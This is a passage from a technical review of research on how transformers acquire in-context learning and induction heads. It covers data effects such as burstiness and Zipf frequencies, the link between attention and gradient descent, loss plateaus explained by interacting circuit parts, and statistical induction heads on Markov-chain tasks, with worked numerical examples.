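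Both strategies give the right answer on bursty sequences, so the team tested each one separately. To measure in-context learning, they showed the model two characters it had never seen, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 randomly assigned. Guessing between the two labels gives 50% accuracy. To measure in-weights learning, they left the query's character out of the context and kept its training label, so a guess is right about once in 1,600 tries.

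| Change in the training data | In-context learning | In-weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| More burstiness: a larger share of bursty sequences | rises | falls |
| More characters: from 100 to 1,600 and then 12,800, using rotated and flipped copies | rises | falls |
| More within-class variation: from one fixed image per character to 20 people's handwriting | tends to rise | falls |
| More unequal frequencies: a higher Zipf exponent | falls | rises for common characters, except at the highest exponent |

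The effect of within-class variation surprised Chan and colleagues, because variation makes the task harder. It made characters harder to memorise, which hurt in-weights learning more than in-context learning. In-context learning also became stronger when each character had several possible labels, with only one used in each sequence.

The last row concerns Zipf's law, under which the item of rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α. With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the models learned only in context. With α = 1, which is close to the value for natural languages, the most common of 12,800 characters makes up about 10% of the data and the top ten about 29%. This was the only setting that preserved both abilities. The models stored the common characters in their weights, while the many rare ones still encouraged learning from context. These models chose well between the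 two labels in the context when the test allowed only those two, but when it allowed any label, they often chose one from outside the context.

Architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks of similar size, including LSTMs, never did better than chance on the in-context test, even though LSTMs had beaten transformers in the experiments of Xie and colleagues. The tasks probably explain the difference, since the one used by Xie and colleagues required the model to recognise which of five familiar patterns was in use, while this one required it to retrieve an arbitrary label attached to a particular image.

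This second task resembles induction, because the model can solve it by finding an earlier image of the same character and copying the label that follows, but Chan and colleagues don't mention induction heads or cite the work on them. They noticed that in-context learning sometimes faded with further training, which became a research topic of its own.

The conflict between the two kinds of learning also occurs in full-sized language models. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation and other tasks, with worked examples in each training prompt. When the examples were random, the models gradually stopped using the context, until even a closely related example barely helped them. When the examples were always similar to the target, the models learned less in their weights and became somewhat more likely to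 copy answers from irrelevant examples. Mixing random and similar examples preserved both kinds of learning. This matches the effect of burstiness. However, these models could already learn in context before fine-tuning, so the experiment concerns how to keep the ability rather than how it first appears.

Azizian and Hasan have a theory of why rare tasks in the training data both help and hurt. A heavy-tailed distribution gives unusual tasks a relatively high probability. For example, the density at a task parameter of 5 is about 2,800 times as high under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom as under a standard normal distribution. A Bayesian predictor then needs less evidence from the prompt to infer such a task, which helps when the tasks it faces after training differ from those in training.

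The drawback of a heavy-tailed distribution is that a limited training set represents it poorly. Azizian and Hasan measure the tail by q, the highest power of the task parameter whose average they require to be finite, so a heavier tail means a lower q. The simpler of their two bounds on the generalisation error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of training tasks, but for 10,000 tasks and a 1% chance of failure it requires q to be at least 14. Their experiments on numerical sequences support the trade-off.

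They also see it in the Omniglot results, but that link is weaker. The exponent that worked best there was the best for keeping both abilities, while in-context learning alone was already strong with equal frequencies.

### Learning a regression rule from the prompt

In the Omniglot task, a model can still copy its answer from the context. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) used problems where copying rarely helps, to test whether a transformer can learn a new task from examples or only look up one it already knows. Each prompt contained pairs (x, y), where x was a random vector of 20 numbers and y = w·x for a hidden weight vector w. The model had to predict y for a new x. Every prompt had a new w, so the model had to work out w from the examples.

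A transformer with 9.5 million parameters came close to the accuracy of least squares, the standard method for this problem and the best possible one here. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Memorisation could not explain this, because even the closest of the 32 million weight vectors seen in training would leave an error of about 0.2. Training transformers this way also worked for other kinds of function. On small decision trees with 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program.

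Garg and colleagues discussed induction heads only in passing. In a footnote, they distinguished their few-shot meaning of in-context learning from the broader one that Olsson and colleagues used. They observed that, unless training began with simpler problems, the loss hardly fell for a long time and then dropped sharply. They compared this with the jump in language models but did not look for a circuit behind it.

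In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) asked which method such a model uses. They proved that a transformer can carry out one step of gradient descent on a linear model, or update a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) with one more example. They then compared trained transformers with these methods, especially on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, where many rules fit the examples perfectly and different methods give different answers.

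The best match depended on the model's depth. One-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. When the examples were noisy, large models matched ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty for that noise. The Bayesian and algorithmic accounts are therefore compatible here, since the algorithm is a way to compute the best answer that the Bayesian account describes.

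Akyürek and colleagues also found that two quantities computed by these methods could be recovered from the model's internal states. The sum of the inputs weighted by their targets became recoverable around layer 7, and the estimated weight vector around layer 12. This makes the algorithmic account more plausible, but several methods compute the same quantities. The paper cites the work on induction heads once, when defining in-context learning, and its analysis does not involve the heads.

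### Attention as a step of gradient descent

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) found a much simpler construction that needs only one attention head. It uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so each example contributes in direct proportion to its score.

Gradient descent improves a rule by repeatedly changing its weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Take the rule y = wx with a single weight that starts at 0. With N examples and learning rate η, one step gives

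w = (η/N) Σ_j y_j x_j

and the prediction for a query x_q is

w x_q = (η/N) Σ_j y_j (x_j x_q).

The second line has the form of linear attention, where x_j x_q is the score between a key and the query, and (η/N) y_j is the value. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 3. With η = 0.2 and N = 2, η/N is 0.1.

| Example | Score: x_j × 3 | y_j | Contribution: 0.1 × score × y_j |
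|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Sum | | | 3.0 |

Gradient descent gives the same answer, since one step moves w from 0 to 1. The correct answer is 6, so one step gets halfway there. The same head also subtracts the new predictions from the examples' targets, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer repeats the calculation on these errors and adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5, which is also the result of a second step of gradient descent. Each layer can therefore carry out one step without storing w or changing the model's weights.

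A transformer that can run an algorithm may not learn to do so in training. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge this about their own proofs, and von Oswald and colleagues note that it is unclear whether training would find the construction in those proofs. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore compared their own construction with trained models. A single layer of linear attention, trained on regression with ten-dimensional inputs, made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, including on inputs outside the training range. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the construction, so training does appear to find the construction, at least in this small model.

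The evidence is weaker for models closer to real transformers. Deeper linear models did better than ordinary gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. For a five-layer model, the team had to fit ten extra parameters to get a close match, and simply rescaling the weights no longer worked. The match was worse with softmax attention and normalisation than with linear attention. All of these models were trained only on regression problems, so they are limited evidence about models trained on text.

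Von Oswald and colleagues made more use of the work on induction heads than the other groups did. They contrast gradient descent with copying by induction heads in their introduction, and suggest in their abstract that such heads could be a special case of gradient descent. Their construction needs each x and its y in a single token, but a normal sequence has them in separate tokens. When they trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, its first layer began to combine neighbouring tokens before performance jumped to the level of one gradient step. This resembles the role of a previous-token head, which combines information from neighbouring tokens for an induction head to use.

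Later research brought the theory closer to standard transformers. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) studied classification with softmax attention and showed that one layer can carry out a step of gradient descent in which examples closer to the query count more and the step size depends on the context. The single-layer models they trained appeared to use this solution. In their formula, the layer adds up the examples' labels, weighted by similarity to the query. If the weighting is sharp enough, almost all the weight falls on the most similar example, and the layer in effect copies that example's label. In that case, the same computation can be described as either gradient descent or copying.

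### How many tasks a model must see

Garg and colleagues also limited the number of weight vectors used in training. With 1,000 vectors, the model still learned in context to some extent, and with 10,000 its error was close to that of the unrestricted model. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this limit more closely in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. They started from the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, under which a model trained on a fixed set of tasks should keep choosing among those tasks even when the prompt shows a new one.

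They trained transformers on K random weight vectors with eight dimensions, with up to 16 noisy examples per prompt, and compared them with two ideal predictors. The first knows the K training tasks and averages over them, with more weight on those that fit the prompt:

weight of task i ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. The second is ridge regression, which is optimal if any weight vector from a normal distribution is possible.

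A one-dimensional case shows how the two predictors differ. Suppose the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, the new task is w = 2.2, and every example is x = 1, y = 2.2. After one example, the first predictor estimates 2.66 and ridge regression estimates 1.76. After five, ridge regression estimates 2.10, but the first predictor estimates 3.00 because the extra examples increase the probability it assigns to w = 3, which is the wrong task.

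With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the first predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. To find where the change happens, Raventós and colleagues gave the models more training sequences without adding tasks, so that each task was repeated more often. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, more repetition generally pushed the models towards memorising their tasks. Beyond a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), it brought them closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

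They ruled out two simple explanations. One was that the models blurred together tasks they couldn't memorise precisely, but the models did better on new tasks than a predictor with the best possible amount of blurring. The other was that the models hadn't trained for long enough, but training smaller models four times as long left their threshold unchanged. These smaller models had a lower threshold, between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also lowered the threshold but made performance worse. When the problem grew from 8 to 32 dimensions, the threshold rose only from about 2^14 to 2^16, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension.

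Raventós and colleagues are extrapolating when they describe the threshold as a phase transition. In each set of training runs, performance changed smoothly with the number of tasks, and they infer that the change would become abrupt with unlimited sequences per task. They also use the term "non-Bayesian" narrowly. Ridge regression is itself Bayesian if one assumes a normal distribution of tasks, so the models depart only from the best prediction for the limited set of tasks they trained on. The results on five concepts are consistent with a threshold, since one would expect a model trained on so few tasks to fail on new ones. The paper mentions induction heads in one sentence on related work and does not use them in its motivation or analysis.

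Research has continued on whether models use memorised tasks or a general method. Azizian and Hasan cite *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) among the studies of how in-weights and in-context learning compete. They also point out that Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. Other recent studies they review find that in-context learning has only limited success on tasks outside the training distribution.

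## Why the onset is sudden: interacting parts in small models (2023–2025)

Olsson and colleagues saw sudden improvements in language models, and Garg and colleagues saw them on regression problems. This is puzzling because each training step changes the weights only slightly, and the training procedure need not change when the improvement occurs. From 2023 onward, several groups studied why the improvements are sudden, using networks small enough to retrain many times.

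The main explanation from studies of small models is that an induction circuit has several parts that help only in combination. While all the parts are weak, strengthening any one of them barely lowers the loss, so training strengthens each of them slowly. As the parts grow stronger, each makes the others more useful, so the circuit finishes forming quickly.

### A loss that depends on a product

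The simplest example has two parameters, a and b, whose product should equal 1:

loss = ½ (1 − ab)²

Gradient descent with learning rate η changes each parameter in proportion to the other:

new a = a + η (1 − ab) b

new b = b + η (1 − ab) a

If b is 0.01, changing a has almost no effect on the product, so the gradient barely changes a. The table shows training when both parameters start at 0.01 and η is 0.5.

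| Step | a and b | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.499 |
| 6 | 0.114 | 0.487 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.439 |
| 10 | 0.529 | 0.259 |
| 12 | 0.893 | 0.020 |
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The first six steps lower the loss by 0.013, and the next six lower it by 0.467. The loss therefore plateaus and then drops, even though the parameters change gradually. They grow by about 50% in each early step, but growth from 0.010 to 0.034 barely changes the loss. If b instead starts at 1 and stays there, the plateau disappears, and the loss falls from 0.490 to 0.123 in the first step and to 0.031 in the second.

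The point a = b = 0 is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Training that starts nearby moves away slowly because the gradient there is small. Starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 adds about six steps. With three factors, moving away takes much longer because the gradient for each parameter is proportional to the product of two small numbers. It takes roughly 200 steps from 0.01 and roughly 2,000 from 0.001.

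Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that a class of deep networks follows the same pattern. If only one layer starts with small weights of size ε, the length of the first plateau does not depend on ε. With two such layers, the length grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, and with three or more, it grows as a power of 1/ε.

The idea is older than transformers. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derived long plateaus and rapid transitions for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Researchers still had to find out whether the parts of an induction circuit interact in this way, and which ones.

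### An induction head with two parameters

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) simplified the Omniglot task of Chan and colleagues by replacing the handwritten characters with random vectors. Each class had a centre drawn from a normal distribution in 63 dimensions, and each item was its class's centre plus a little noise. As before, eight labelled items preceded the target, but there were only 32 possible labels. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier.

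This setup was enough to reproduce the main effects of the training data that Chan and colleagues had found.

To study the onset, Reddy included training sequences with new classes and random labels, which a network can solve only from the context. Accuracy on these sequences first rose slowly as the network learned to guess among the eight labels in the context, a strategy that raises accuracy from 1 in 32 (3%) to 1 in 8 (12.5%). Accuracy then jumped to nearly 100% when the first-layer head started attending to the previous token and the second-layer head to the correct label, as in an induction circuit.

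Reddy then replaced both attention layers with a formula containing three adjustable numbers. They set how strongly each token attends to the previous one, how strongly the target attends to a label whose preceding item matches it, and how strongly the target attends to labels in general. With a trained classifier on top, this model made the same jump, even when Reddy fixed the general attention to labels at zero, leaving only the two numbers that define an induction head. This simpler version also reproduced the effects of the training data.

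A further simplification shows how the parts interact. Let p be the strength of attention to the previous token, m the strength of matching, and c how well the classifier recognises the labels it receives. With N items in the context and L possible labels,

y = m e^p / (e^p + N)

z = c (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

z′ = c e^y / (e^y + 2N)

loss = ln(1 + (N − 1) e^(−z) + (L − N) e^(−z′)).

Here z is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context, and z′ is its lead over labels outside the context. The fraction e^y / (e^y + 2N) is the share of the target's attention that goes to the correct label. For N = 8, this share is 16% with strong matching but no preference for the previous token (m = 10, p = 0). With a strong preference for the previous token but no matching (m = 0, p = 4), it is 6%, the same as if attention were spread evenly. With both, it is 99.7%.

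All three parameters start at zero, where the loss with 32 labels is ln 32, or 3.47. Only c has a nonzero gradient there, because m has no effect while c is zero, and p has no effect while m is zero. In the slow stage that follows, c grows and the classifier increasingly favours labels that occur in the context, which lowers the loss towards ln 8, or 2.08. Once c is large enough, m and p grow quickly and the loss falls steeply. Reddy attributes the steepness to nested softmaxes, with the first layer's feeding into the second layer's, which feeds into the classifier's.

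If every possible label appears in the context, picking a label from the context is no better than picking any label, so the formula predicts that c has no gradient at the start either. In Reddy's test with eight labels and eight items, only two of six runs of the few-parameter model found the in-context solution, and the other four settled on a worse one. The full network also failed to learn the in-context solution reliably. The easier skill that the network learns during the slow stage therefore helps the induction head form.

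### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Reddy's experiments changed the task or simplified the network, but most of the evidence on timing came from watching several quantities rise together. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened in training. They returned to Omniglot with a shorter task, in which the network sees two characters with their labels and then a query showing one of the two. Each sequence uses a random pair of five possible labels, so remembering a character's label from earlier sequences doesn't help.

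Their network had two attention-only layers with eight heads each. It soon learned to divide its prediction between the two labels in the context, which gives 50% accuracy instead of the 20% expected from guessing among all five. After a plateau at this level, accuracy rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The network could then handle characters and pairs of labels it had not seen in training.

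The team's method, called clamping, sets chosen activations to ideal values throughout training. The rest of the network then learns as if that part of the circuit were already complete, just as fixing *b* at 1 in the toy example let *a* be learned quickly. Clamping shows which unfinished parts delayed the others, whereas ablating a finished model does not. The team fixed activations rather than weights because networks with different random starting weights store the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so first-layer weights from one trained network fit poorly in another.

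Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into five computations, two in the previous-token head (attention and copying) and three in the induction head (reading its inputs, matching and copying). They then clamped different combinations of them in a network with only one active second-layer head.

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
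| Attention to the previous token | Rest of the circuit | Similar to the curve with nothing fixed |
| Attention to the previous token and copying of its identity | Matching and label copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Label copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and label copying | Matching | Nearly a smooth exponential decline |
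| Previous-token head and matching | Label copying | Smooth exponential decline without a plateau |

Giving the network perfect attention to the previous token removes little of the delay on its own. Supplying the complete output of a previous-token head shortens the drop considerably, and supplying label copying removes most of the plateau. The sudden drop disappears only when the network has a single part left to learn. The team concluded that the phase change comes mainly from the interaction of the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of labels. Earlier explanations had concentrated on the first two and often treated copying as easy.

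When the team supplied the output of the previous-token head, they kept it separate from the current token's own information. A normal network has to disentangle the two, so some of the time saved may come from this easier input.

Singh and colleagues also used clamping to explain why some datasets delay the onset. Having more character classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while having more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full network. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, though they did not test this.

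The team also compared clamping with the more common method of tracking each part through ordinary training. At each snapshot, they made the matching perfect and measured the remaining loss, which indicates how well the network can copy labels. By this measure, copying also seemed to develop suddenly, even though it improves smoothly when it is the only part left to learn. Sudden jumps in attention scores, including the prefix-matching score, are therefore weak evidence that any one part is hard to learn or forms suddenly by itself.

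Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) also found that few quantities matter in a similar circuit. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, they proved that training in a simplified two-layer transformer stays within 19 dimensions, and observed that 3 of them account for the appearance of the induction head.

### Several heads doing the same job

All eight second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' full network became induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other head had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head reached 98% accuracy when it was the only active head in its layer, and the other seven together did about as well without it. The heads' contributions add up, and each can largely make up for the loss of another. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time, a method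 that can miss this kind of redundancy.

The network learned the task even when it was trained with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. This worked for every choice of head, but the loss dropped later than with all eight.

The layers were also connected in a more complicated way than the standard diagram shows. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. One of them supplied at least three induction heads, and the strongest induction head could use input from any of the three previous-token heads. The other five first-layer heads helped with copying. When the team removed those five but kept the second layer's attention fixed, accuracy fell to 34%, because the induction heads had been reading label information that passed through the removed heads. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left accuracy at 99.85%, as one would expect if their main role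 is to direct attention.

### Sudden drops without an induction head

If interacting parts are enough to cause a sudden drop in the loss, the drop should also occur in networks that have no induction heads. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one layer of linear attention on the regression task of Garg and colleagues. Each token holds both an input x and its target y, so the network does not need a previous-token head. Copying an earlier target does not solve the task either.

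In the simplest version with separate keys and queries, the network's prediction is

ŷ = Σ_i v_i (h · k_i)(q_i · x_q),

where x_q is the query input, h is the average of y x over the examples, and v_i, k_i and q_i are the value, key and query weights of head i. Each head's contribution is a product of three trained quantities that all start small, so training begins near a saddle point, as in the toy example.

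Here the loss falls in several steps. The inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and the directions with the most variance affect the loss most. One head grows and learns the direction with the largest variance, while the others stay small. After another plateau, a different head learns the direction with the next largest variance. For long contexts, each drop in the loss is about as large as the variance of the direction learned. If the variances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss plateaus at about 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The time a head takes to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of that direction's variance, so the last direction takes about 16 times as long as the first.

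Theoretical studies often simplify attention by merging the key and query matrices into one. Zhang and colleagues showed that when this version starts from small weights, its training loss has just one plateau and one drop. Both versions end with the same solution, approximately least squares regression, so the number of drops depends on how the network's weights are arranged.

The number of plateaus in the loss also depends on the size of each head. If a head has several key-query pairs but only one value weight, the main delay comes before that value weight has grown, and the remaining pairs in the head then learn quickly. In a problem with eight input directions, the loss had eight clear plateaus with one pair per head, four with two pairs, and two with four.

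Larger starting weights shortened all the plateaus, and the largest weights removed them, leaving a curve that fell fastest at the beginning. Intermediate weights produced a mix of the two shapes, which Zhang and colleagues compare with the emergence of induction heads in language models.

These results limit Reddy's explanation, because the loss drops suddenly even with linear attention, which has no softmax. Nested softmax functions therefore can't be necessary for abrupt learning in general, though they may well make the drop steeper in networks that have them. When Zhang and colleagues added softmax to their networks, the merged version still had one drop and the separate version still had several.

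Other analyses describe how heads come to learn different parts of the task. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) attributes each step in linear attention to the first inactive head to pass a threshold. That head becomes active and learns the largest component that no other head has learned. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), softmax heads first compete for the same attention pattern and then specialise one after another. Transformers trained on Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the few before it, also learn in stages.

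### Progress during the plateau

A network can keep learning while its loss is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied this mainly with a simple arithmetic task. The network reads 16 numbers and must output the first number, followed by the remainder when the sum of each neighbouring pair is divided by 17. If the input starts with 3, 5, 16, the correct output starts with 3, 8, 4. A transformer with one layer and one linear-attention head can learn to do this perfectly, but only after a plateau.

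During the plateau, the network had already learned to copy the first number but tended to repeat itself on the rest. Within about 50 training steps, around 80% of its outputs matched the next one, and its internal vectors at different output positions pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical directions). Neither pattern was present before training. The networks studied by Reddy and by Singh and colleagues also learned a partial solution first, picking labels from the context without matching the items.

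Gopalani and Hu also measured the share of attention that went to the numbers needed for each output. It rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over the full training run, and the increase was already noticeable between steps 50 and 150, while the loss hardly moved. To test whether attention caused the delay, they changed it during training. Multiplying the attention to the correct positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. When they supplied the attention weights and embeddings of a trained network, the rest of the network learned without a significant plateau. Supplying only a trained perceptron or only trained embeddings didn't help.

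*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar result for another artificial task, in which each output depends on a few of the inputs. The loss fell in jumps as the network learned the correct attention pattern for one output at a time. The order and timing of the jumps differed between random starting points. Biasing the attention towards the correct pattern removed the plateau.

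The evidence that attention is the bottleneck in these tasks is strong because both groups intervened on it directly. Gopalani and Hu could not explain why the network learns the right attention so slowly, or why its outputs and internal vectors become so uniform. The uniform vectors may be only a symptom, since *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) found that plateaus in feed-forward networks lasted about as long whether or not the vectors fully collapsed in this way.

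Gopalani and Hu found the same signs early in the training of real language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between internal vectors rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu did not intervene on attention in these models, so the measurements do not establish what causes the pattern in large models. The bump that Olsson and colleagues described came much later, after billions of tokens, so it may have a different cause.

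### What a sudden drop reveals about the mechanism

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides evidence that particular training texts do not trigger the onset of induction. In language models, the training samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, although the heads formed abruptly. Influential samples from earlier or later in training worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the period when the heads formed. The heads still developed with 95% of the samples in that period masked. These results fit the idea that ordinary data strengthens the parts gradually until their combined effect becomes visible.

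The shape of the loss curve is little help in identifying the interacting parts. Regression, modular sums and label matching all produce a plateau and then a drop, although they require different computations. More than one circuit can also solve the same task. When Singh and colleagues forced a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label, the plateau disappeared, just as it did with perfect matching. The network learned to copy both labels from the context and subtract the wrong one.

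Interacting parts can also produce a smooth loss curve. Larger starting weights can remove a plateau without changing the parts involved, and in a large model many small drops at different times could blend into a gradual decline.

For language models, this means that the bump in the loss is good evidence that several parts became useful together, but not that those parts were induction heads. The main rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues considered, that the model learns many combinations of heads at once, would also predict a sudden change. Their smeared-key experiment is stronger evidence for induction. The change was still abrupt in that experiment, and the clamping results suggest this was because the models still had to learn matching and copying together, even though they no longer needed a previous-token head.

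## Learning pair statistics in stages: Markov-chain tasks (2023–2024)

The networks studied by Reddy and by Singh and colleagues paused at a partial solution, favouring labels from the context without matching them to the right item. Tasks based on Markov chains make such pauses easier to study, because researchers can write down the predictions of both the partial solution and the best possible one.

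A Markov chain generates a sequence in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one. These probabilities can be written as a table with one row per symbol. The row for the symbol 2, for example, might give 0 a probability of 0.5, 1 a probability of 0.4 and 2 a probability of 0.1. A network that sees a sequence but not the table must estimate the current symbol's row from the sequence. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generated a new table for every training sequence, so the network could not rely on memorising a fixed set of tables.

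### Three predictions for one sequence

Edelman and colleagues illustrate the task with 15 symbols from a chain with three possible symbols, written here in groups of five:

10112 02110 11112

The simplest strategy gives each symbol a probability of one third. Counting single symbols does better on average. The sequence has three 0s, nine 1s and three 2s, so this strategy gives 1 a probability of 0.6. Counting pairs uses only the symbols that followed earlier copies of the current symbol, 2. One earlier 2 was followed by a 0 and the other by a 1, so 0 and 1 each get a probability of 0.5.

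Two observations are too few to rule out a third symbol. If every possible row of the table is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds one to each count:

p(next = j) = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

Here i is the current symbol, c_ij is the number of times j has followed i, N_i is the number of times any symbol has followed i, and k is the number of symbols.

| Prediction | 0 | 1 | 2 | Loss if 0 comes next |
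|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Single counts | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Pair counts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Pair counts, plus one | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The next symbol was 0, so in this case the single counts did worse than a uniform guess. The formula ignores a little information that the first symbol gives about the chain. This omission and the 1s added to the counts hardly matter in a long sequence.

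An induction head computes the pair counts if it attends to all earlier matches equally. Every symbol that came after an earlier 2 has the same predecessor, so it gets the same attention score. In the example, the head splits its attention between the sixth symbol, 0, and the eighth, 1, and copies both with equal weight. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, write the result as a fraction:

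output(s) = (times s followed the current symbol) / (times any symbol followed it)

The head's output also depends on how strongly it attends to matching positions. Suppose the two matching positions each score b higher than the other 13, and the head copies whatever it attends to.

| Margin b | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
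| 6 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With no margin, the output is exactly the single-count prediction, so a network can predict from single counts before it has learned to match anything, as long as it can copy.

### From single counts to pair counts

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers with one head per layer, mostly on sequences of 100 symbols from chains with two or three symbols. Throughout training, they measured how far the network's predictions were from those of each of the three strategies, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

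The network's predictions were nearly uniform at first, and its loss fell quickly as they moved towards the single counts. The loss then stayed for a long time at about the level that single counts would give. Finally it dropped close to the best possible value as the predictions moved from the single counts towards the pair counts. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though the last drop came at different times.

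The attention patterns changed along with the predictions. By the end of training, they matched those of an induction circuit, with the second layer attending to the symbols that followed each earlier copy of the current symbol. One-layer networks never did noticeably better than predictions based on counts of single symbols, even with eight times as much training.

The stages also occurred in a harder version of the task, in which each symbol depends on the previous two. A network with three heads per layer moved from uniform predictions to using counts of single symbols, then pairs, then triples. In these networks, different first-layer heads attended to symbols at different distances back.

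### When the easier solution gets in the way

To test whether the single-count stage helps or hinders learning pair counts, Edelman and colleagues trained networks only on chains in which all symbols are equally common in the long run. On such chains, predicting from single counts is no better than guessing uniformly. These networks had no plateau at the single-count level, but they still formed an induction circuit and predicted well on ordinary chains.

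They then added sequences in which the next symbol doesn't depend on the current one, so counting single symbols is the best strategy. The added sequences made up a quarter of the data and didn't replace any of the original ones. Networks trained with the extra data formed the induction head later but ended with a somewhat lower loss. The comparison used chains with four symbols and ten random seeds per condition.

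The result is good evidence that data favouring single counts delay the learning of pair counts. The network might settle into the easier solution and leave it only slowly, or the added sequences might penalise matching directly. In those sequences, pair counts use only about a quarter of the relevant observations, so they are noisier than single counts, and training on these sequences rewards spreading attention evenly. The main paper says only that the simpler solution "may delay" the better one, while the workshop abstract of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* omits the "may".

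An easier solution sometimes helps a network learn a harder one instead of hindering it. In Reddy's task, learning to favour labels from the context helped the induction head form, whereas the Markov-chain network could learn pair counts without first relying on single counts.

### Why matching comes before looking back

To study the order in which the layers learn, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to two sets of weights. The numbers v_d set how strongly the first layer looks back d positions, and the table W sets how strongly the second layer matches one symbol with another. The score for the next symbol s is

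score(s) = Σ_j [x_j = s] Σ_d v_d W(x_T, x_(j−d))

where x_T is the current symbol and the bracket is 1 if position j holds s and 0 otherwise. This gives pair counts if only v_1 is nonzero and W matches each symbol with itself. It gives single counts if only v_0 is nonzero and all entries of W are equal.

Edelman and colleagues started with all weights equal and calculated the first two steps of gradient descent for chains with two symbols. In a long sequence, the first step strengthens W about four times as much for identical symbols as for different ones. This step doesn't usefully train the first layer, since it favours d = 0 and then shorter distances over longer ones. v_1 becomes the largest only in the second step, when W already favours identical symbols, because looking back one position doesn't help unless a later layer compares the result with the current symbol.

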